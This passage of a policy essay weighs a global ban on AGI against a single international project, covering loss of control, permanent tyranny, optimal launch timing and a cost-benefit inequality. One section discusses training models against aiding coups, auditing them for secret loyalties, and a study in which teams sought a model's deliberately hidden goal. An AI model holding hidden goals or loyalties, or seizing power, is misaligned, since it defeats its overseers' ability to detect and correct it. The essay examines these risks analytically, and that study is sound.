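While it holds, a ban protects against loss of control better than a central project does, because nobody builds the dangerous system. A central project has to solve alignment, or recognise in time that it hasn't. A very patient project might hold off for as long as a ban would last, but its staff would already have the hardware, and their leaders would be asking for results.

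If the ban is going to fail, a single joint project might be safer. Suppose the ban would probably last five years and end with a secret project building AGI carelessly, while a careful joint project could finish in four. This is the strongest safety argument for centralisation, but it requires the project to be both fast and careful, and alignment to be solvable in about four years.

A ban and a single AGI project are both dangerous for freedom. The enforcers of a ban may acquire intrusive powers, but they wouldn't have AGI, while the controller of a single project might have both. Rival states would also survive under a ban, and Caplan's estimates suggest that their survival matters more for freedom than how strict the laws are.

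Carlsmith adds that a ban might even make concentrated power less likely, by giving societies time to strengthen their checks and balances. A government that doubts the risk of loss of control might still join a ban to stop a rival from gaining military supremacy.

Durability is an advantage in a ban, but not clearly in a single controller. A ban gets weaker as AGI becomes cheaper to build, and governments can choose to end it. A successful controller could use its superior AI to find violators, so it might keep its monopoly for as long as it wanted. That would be reassuring if it governed well, but if it governed badly, its victims would have no obvious way to end its rule.

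Scher and colleagues expect the ban they propose to end with a cautious project under international monitoring, so even supporters of a ban may eventually need ways to keep the people running a central project honest.

### What could keep a controller honest?

Carlsmith's safeguards against abuse (divided oversight, expiry dates and transparency) have each worked somewhere, though never against an organisation that had AGI.

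The 2026 proposal takes its division of authority from the European Coal and Steel Community. Six countries, some of them recent enemies, put their coal and steel industries under a common executive. National ministers could block some of its decisions, and an assembly could dismiss it. The community began work in 1952, a little over two years after the French government proposed it. This is good evidence that former enemies can quickly set up shared control of an important industry. But the members were by then on the same side in the Cold War, under American protection, and none of them could have used a stock of steel to overpower the other five.

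Forethought takes the idea of an expiry date from Intelsat, an international satellite organisation. An interim agreement signed in 1964 gave the United States a majority of the votes. A permanent agreement replaced it in 1973 and capped any member's share at 40%, so the United States gave up its majority on roughly the promised terms. However, the Soviet Union stayed out and helped found a rival network in 1971. The two satellite networks could coexist peacefully, but a second AGI project would defeat the purpose of the first.

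Expiry dates work better when people know what they are renewing. After the attacks of September 2001, a temporary section of the USA PATRIOT Act widened the government's access to business records. Congress renewed it several times while intelligence agencies secretly used it to collect the phone records of millions of Americans. Edward Snowden, an intelligence contractor, exposed the programme in 2013. Congress ended the bulk collection when the section next came up for renewal in 2015, and let the section lapse in 2020.

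*AI-Enabled Coups* proposes safeguards for the AI itself. Developers would train models to refuse to help with a coup, no matter who asked, and outside auditors would test them for secret loyalties. Several independent groups would have access to the same capabilities, and no single person would command enough military AI to seize power.

Some early evidence suggests that audits can work. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only use the model as a customer would, and it failed. This supports giving auditors much deeper access than the public has, but it doesn't show that they would catch a loyalty that a skilled insider had worked hard to conceal, perhaps with the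 help of a more capable AI.

Most of these safeguards work only if somebody outside the project is strong enough to enforce them. A court can remove a president if the army obeys the court, and members can renegotiate a treaty if they can still threaten to leave. Once a project could disarm every other country, nobody outside it could enforce an expiry date. Its members would therefore have to build the limits into the AI before the AI became that powerful, so that it stopped obeying the board when the board's term ended. That would require an AI that reliably put its written rules above the orders of the people running it, which is itself an alignment problem.

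## When would a ban do more harm than good?

Even if a ban on AGI worked as its supporters hope, with no cheating, no police overreach and no war, people would have to wait for whatever good a safe superintelligence would do, and many would die waiting. A delay of a few decades could determine whether people alive now die of old age, though it hardly matters if we count everyone who might ever live.

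### The cost to people alive today

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) works out when to launch superintelligence if only the people now alive count. He thinks AI development is more like risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease than like Russian roulette, to which some critics compare it. His reason is that about 170,000 people die every day, and the rest of us will eventually die too.

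Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left to live. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would end ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, or a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, average life expectancy after launching is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 years if *x* is below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%.

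The 97% figure is based on counting 1,400 years of life as 35 times as good as 40. It is not a recommendation, because few people would accept a 97% chance of dying today for a 3% chance of a very long life. Bostrom's later models account for this reluctance and for the option of waiting while safety research makes the launch less dangerous.

Each year of waiting reduces the risk of the launch, but some people die who would have benefited from it. From his formula for the best launch date, it follows that waiting is worthwhile as long as the risk is above

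(*m*<sub>0</sub> − *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*m*<sub>0</sub> + *s*).

Here *m*<sub>0</sub> is today's yearly death rate, which he sets at 1/40, and *m*<sub>1</sub> is the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. *s* is the speed of safety progress, which is about 0.105 if research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. The waiting times below come from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and the second column comes from the formula above.

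| Yearly cut in risk | Launch when risk falls below | Wait if risk starts at 20% | Wait if it starts at 50% | Wait if it starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 3% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait in this model is never more than ten years, however fast or slow the research. A longer wait isn't worthwhile when research is slow, because people die in the meantime for very little extra safety, or when it is fast, because the work is soon done.

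The results are sensitive to the assumptions. With a 50% risk that falls by 1% a year, launching at once is best in the model. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, waiting 29 years is best. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, launching at once is best again.

Carlsmith thinks Bostrom's annual death rate of 2.5% is much too high. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, which is 0.75%. Bostrom's rate gives the right average lifespan, but it spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people now alive will die decades from now. For a delay of a few years, Carlsmith's rate is closer to the truth. If research cuts the risk by 10% a year, using Carlsmith's rate in Bostrom's formula lowers the launch threshold from 19% to 6%. With a starting risk of 50%, the wait then grows from nine years to 20. A realistic answer is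 probably in between, because today's population will die faster as it ages.

The best date also differs from person to person. Someone who is old or seriously ill has little to lose from an early launch and may not live to see a late one, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait. Bostrom points out that giving extra weight to the worst-off would therefore usually mean launching sooner.

He does favour a short pause at a late stage. He thinks researchers would learn most about safety once they had the finished system to test, so he would move quickly to AGI and then wait some months or a few years before deploying it fully, an approach he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". A ban would stop development before there was an AGI to test. But his plan needs a developer that can hold an AGI for a year without losing control of it, having it stolen or watching a rival launch first. Scher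 and colleagues expect humanity not to survive the first serious failure of a very capable system, so on their view testing an AGI before deployment may be as dangerous as deploying it.

In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reads Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as an argument for accelerating AI, a position he finds "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis doesn't support any particular policy, but a critic in the LessWrong discussion predicts that people will quote the paper in favour of acceleration anyway. A reply there, apparently from Bostrom, says that all things considered he wouldn't endorse counting only existing people, though that may be one part of a better view.

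### The cost to future generations

Bostrom's earlier essay "Astronomical Waste" (2003) counts everyone who might ever live and reaches a very different answer. He estimated that if humanity could one day settle the nearby galaxies, each second of delay would lose at least 100 trillion potential human lives. But because galaxies last for billions of years, starting ten million years late would waste less than 1% of that time, while extinction would waste all of it. He concluded that a utilitarian should accept a delay of more than ten million years to reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

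Barnett questions several assumptions behind this argument: that a civilisation twice as large is twice as valuable, that the people alive today are replaceable, and that people would build an equally good future after millions of years of delay. If human values are as fragile as many people worried about AI believe, they could change a great deal in that time even without AI.

The ten-million-year figure also holds only if the delay itself is safe. Nuclear war or an engineered pandemic could destroy civilisation while everyone waits for better AI. Carlsmith puts such risks at about 0.1% a year, or 10% a century. At that rate, waiting ten years adds one percentage point of risk, so a ban that reduces AI risk by one point is worth a delay of only about ten years.

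Carlsmith uses this figure and the 0.75% death rate to estimate when delay is worthwhile. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both dangers completely, he says, it is worth waiting as long as each year of delay reduces the risk from AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point. The low end roughly fits someone who cares only whether humanity survives, and the high end someone who gives full weight to individual deaths. He thinks researchers could quite easily achieve this for some years, but perhaps not for decades, because they would solve the easiest problems first.

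So the right time to stop waiting comes well before the risk reaches zero. Suppose research removes a twentieth of the remaining risk each year. At a 10% risk, another year of waiting removes half a point, five times the background danger of a tenth of a point a year. At 2%, it removes only a tenth of a point, so another year adds as much danger as it removes. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* finds on similar reasoning that accepting an AI risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity. It also finds that accepting even more would be rational for selfish people who want to live longer, so sharing safety techniques might encourage them to launch when humanity would do better to wait.

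Carlsmith criticises advocates who would keep a ban in place when the risk is already 1% or less, or until someone formally proves that AI is safe. By setting the standard that high, they ignore what happens to the world in the meantime.

The background risk may not stay at 0.1%, though. Existing AI could make biological weapons easier to develop, which would make waiting more dangerous. It could also reduce the harm of waiting by helping to prevent pandemics or cure diseases. Bostrom gives the example of a treatment that, within five years, cuts age-related decline by 90%. A 50-year delay would then do existing people less harm than a ten-year delay does now. A ban that left medical AI alone would therefore be easier to justify than one that stopped it too.

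### How a pause becomes permanent

All these calculations assume that people end the ban at a sensible time. In 2023 Barnett estimated a 10% to 50% chance of legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed, predictable end date, though they need not be permanent. The range is his personal judgement, but he describes three ways such restrictions could come about.

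Governments could write an open-ended ban into law, as many have done for human cloning, or keep extending a temporary one. In Germany, an earlier government had decided to phase out nuclear power, but a later one planned to keep reactors running longer. After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, it suspended that plan and shut the oldest reactors for three months. They never reopened. Parliament voted that summer to close the rest, and the last three shut in 2023. Because the moratorium mostly restored an old policy that had broad support, it is better evidence that a pause can help people who already want a ban than that pauses tend to be extended. Barnett thinks an AI pause could attract similar allies, such as people afraid of losing their jobs.

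Regulation can also be so strict that it amounts to a ban. It is legal to build nuclear power stations in the United States, but the country's nuclear capacity has barely grown since 1990. High construction costs and cheap gas explain part of this, but Barnett also blames regulators who could keep raising their requirements. A rule requiring developers to prove their AI is safe, which Barnett doubts they could do within decades, would have the same effect.

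A long ban could also become harder to lift as chips and methods improved. If chips kept getting cheaper at their historical rate, computation would cost about a sixteenth as much after ten years, and developers might also have better methods ready to use. Lifting the ban all at once would let them make a sudden jump in capability, with no experience of the systems in between. Barnett expects governments to foresee this and extend the ban, which would make the eventual jump even bigger. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would reduce the problem by restricting research into chips and training methods, while a law that limited only training runs would make it worse.

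Bostrom suggests a more psychological reason for endless postponement, which is that officials might prefer to wait a little longer each time the launch date arrived, like a swimmer who has decided to go in but keeps standing at the edge of the cold water. Even rational officials might keep delaying, because the people in charge might always be fairly young and healthy, with more to gain from waiting than the sick and the old. Competition would normally end this procrastination, but a single international body with wide discretion would have no competitor.

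He therefore thinks the danger depends on the kind of pause. If a company pauses while it is ahead, the pause ends on its own once a rival catches up. A government moratorium can last longer, especially if it grows out of a political movement that makes superintelligence disreputable. A tightly enforced worldwide ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development can't continue elsewhere. He also mentions more limited options, such as an agreement between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres are idle.

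A ban on AGI is unlikely both to fail soon and to last forever, though some critics fear both. If AGI becomes cheap to build and governments can't monitor research, the ban will probably fail within years or decades. It could last for centuries only if enforcement became far more effective than most critics think possible. Carlsmith thinks it would be a serious mistake never to build superintelligence, but he also doubts that humanity could stick to such a decision.

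### Lifting restrictions in stages

Carlsmith proposes licensing rules that apply at every level of capability and require approval before each step, rather than one long pause followed by unrestricted development. The safety standard could change with circumstances. If an illegal project were catching up, regulators might approve a careful developer's system that they would otherwise have held back, because refusing would let a worse developer take the lead.

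Regulators could deal with much of the problem of a sudden jump by raising a limit on training compute by a small factor, testing the systems that developers built under it, and then deciding whether to raise it again. They could also lower the limit if the tests went badly.

Bostrom has modelled a simpler version, in which a developer tests a finished system repeatedly and decides after each test whether to launch. Under the best policy, the developer launches early if the system keeps passing and waits longer if it keeps failing, which works better than any launch date fixed in advance. But the tests in his model can usually identify a terrible system without reliably distinguishing a 10% risk of catastrophe from a 20% one. If real tests are no better, officials will have to rely on judgement to approve some steps, and people who want certainty will always have a reason to object.

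The bigger obstacle is secrecy, because foreign inspectors who examine a system could pass its methods to developers in their own country. Governments might therefore find it easier to keep refusing every request, which is another way a temporary ban could become permanent.

Whether a ban does more harm than good also depends on the voting rules for ending it. Under the draft treaty, restrictions would continue until every member of the council agreed to lift them. If they instead lapsed every five years unless all members voted to renew them, a permanent ban would be much less likely, but a single country could end the ban before anyone was ready.

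### One inequality

A rough calculation can put these dangers on one scale. A ban is better than no ban if

*p*<sub>0</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub> > (*q*<sub>1</sub> − *q*<sub>0</sub>)*b* + *rT*.

The chance of loss of control is *p*<sub>0</sub> without the ban and *p*<sub>1</sub> with it, including the years after the ban ends. The chance of permanent tyranny is *q*<sub>0</sub> without the ban and *q*<sub>1</sub> with it. Such a tyranny would be *b* times as bad as extinction. The yearly risk of some other existential catastrophe is *r*, and the ban delays superintelligence by *T* years.

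Suppose a ban would reduce the chance of loss of control from 20% to 10%, and delay superintelligence by 20 years with a background risk of 0.1% a year. The ban removes ten percentage points of risk and the delay adds two, for a net reduction of eight. If tyranny is as bad as extinction, the ban is worthwhile as long as it raises the chance of permanent tyranny by less than eight points. The limit is 16 points if tyranny is half as bad, and four points if it is twice as bad. These numbers are invented to show how the terms interact and are not estimates.

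Whether a ban does more harm than good depends heavily on how long it lasts. Even if the ban in this example added no risk of tyranny, the background risk would cancel its whole gain after about 100 years. A ban that prevented AGI forever would reduce *p*<sub>1</sub> to zero and gain 20 points, but the background risk would cancel that gain too in a little over 200 years.

The inequality treats every loss of control as equivalent to extinction, adds up risks that overlap, and assumes that safe superintelligence would remove all other existential risks. It also treats *p*<sub>1</sub> and *T* as independent, although a longer ban would normally allow more safety research. A war started to enforce the ban would need its own term on the right-hand side, as would a police state that lasted 40 years and then fell.

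The inequality also leaves out the deaths of people who might have lived to benefit from superintelligence. At 0.75% a year, 15% of the people now alive would die during a 20-year delay. Those deaths alone outweigh the ten points gained for someone who cares only about existing people and expects superintelligence to end ageing. If the same ban lasted five years, fewer than 4% would die, and the ban would look worthwhile again. The deaths are still tragic to someone who also counts all future generations, but they make little difference to the total.

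### Which terms people dispute

People on different sides could accept the inequality and still disagree about nearly every number in it.

| Who | Disputed term | Their view | Effect on the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares | *p*<sub>0</sub> | Superintelligence built with today's methods would almost certainly kill everyone | Almost any cost is worth paying |
| Barnett | *p*<sub>0</sub>, *q*<sub>1</sub> | The evidence for catastrophe is weak, and a ban of many decades might need a police state | Small gain, large cost |
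| Internet Governance Project | *p*<sub>1</sub> | The great powers would cheat | Little or no gain |
| Scher and colleagues | *q*<sub>0</sub> | The present course carries the greater risk of tyranny | The tyranny term favours the ban |
| Bostrom, counting only existing people | *rT* | Ordinary deaths are the main cost of waiting | Only a fairly short delay is worthwhile |

A failed ban could even make *p*<sub>1</sub> higher than *p*<sub>0</sub> by leaving development to the least careful states or by causing a sudden jump when it ended. The left-hand side would then be negative, and a ban could be worthwhile only if it also made tyranny less likely.

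Scher and colleagues think a ban would make permanent tyranny less likely. If they are right, the chance of tyranny with a ban (*q*<sub>1</sub>) is lower than the chance without one (*q*<sub>0</sub>), and the tyranny term becomes a benefit. If a ban cuts that chance from 10% to 5%, and tyranny is as bad as extinction, the five-point reduction outweighs the two points lost to delay in the example. The ban would then be worthwhile even if it did nothing about loss of control.

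Carlsmith leaves the question open. A ban would give societies time to strengthen their checks and balances, but its enforcers could abuse their power, and democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states. He also points out that time helps safety research more reliably than it helps politics. Researchers seldom know less about alignment after ten more years of work, but power can easily become more concentrated in that time. Showing that a ban would give researchers more time therefore doesn't show that *q*<sub>1</sub> is lower.

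### Is permanent tyranny worse than extinction?

The remaining term, *b*, is mostly a moral question. One way to set it is to value a free and flourishing future at 100 and extinction at 0. A permanent tyranny worth 50 then has a *b* of 0.5. A tyranny no better than extinction has a *b* of 1, and one as bad as the free future is good, worth −100, has a *b* of 2.

Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99% of humanity, because the survivors of the second war could rebuild and civilisation might then last for a very long time. Toby Ord applies similar reasoning to tyranny in *The Precipice* (2020). He counts an inescapable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, like extinction, because both destroy humanity's long-term potential. If most of the future's value lies in what free people might achieve over millions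 of years, both outcomes lose nearly all of it, and *b* is close to 1 even if daily life under the tyranny is bearable.

This depends on the tyranny being permanent. A regime with a 1% chance of collapsing each year has about an even chance of falling within 70 years, and less than a 5% chance of lasting 300. Extinction is certain to be permanent, but we can only predict whether a tyranny would be, and no permanent regime has ever existed. Anyone who isn't sure that the regime would last should lower *b*.

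In his chapter on totalitarianism, Caplan suggests that an eternity of it might be worse than extinction. Some views about future people support him. Many philosophers believe that we have a strong reason not to create a person who will be miserable, but no comparable reason to create one who will be happy. If this view, known as the Asymmetry, is right, a cruel tyranny harms the people born into it, whereas extinction doesn't harm the people it prevents from being born. The longer the tyranny lasts and the more people it rules, the further *b* rises above 1.

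People alive today might reasonably answer differently for themselves. Billions live under authoritarian governments, and few of them would rather be dead. A permanent tyranny could be much worse than those governments, particularly for minorities it persecuted, but most people would probably still prefer it to dying. If we count only the interests of people alive today, *b* is therefore likely to be below 1.

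A low *b* may also weaken the case for a ban, because loss of control need not mean extinction. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence is far from certain to kill everyone. If it kept people alive but permanently took all their power, the result would resemble a tyranny run by a machine. Someone who thinks life under a human dictator is much better than extinction should probably think the same of life under such a machine, and give that part of the risk less than full weight.

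These moral disagreements can change the answer, but usually by less than the factual ones. In the example, raising *b* from 0.5 to 2 lowers the acceptable increase in the risk of tyranny from 16 percentage points to four. Estimates of *p*<sub>0</sub> range from well under 1% to almost 100%, so the same ban could be pointless or worth almost any harm it caused, depending on which estimate is right.
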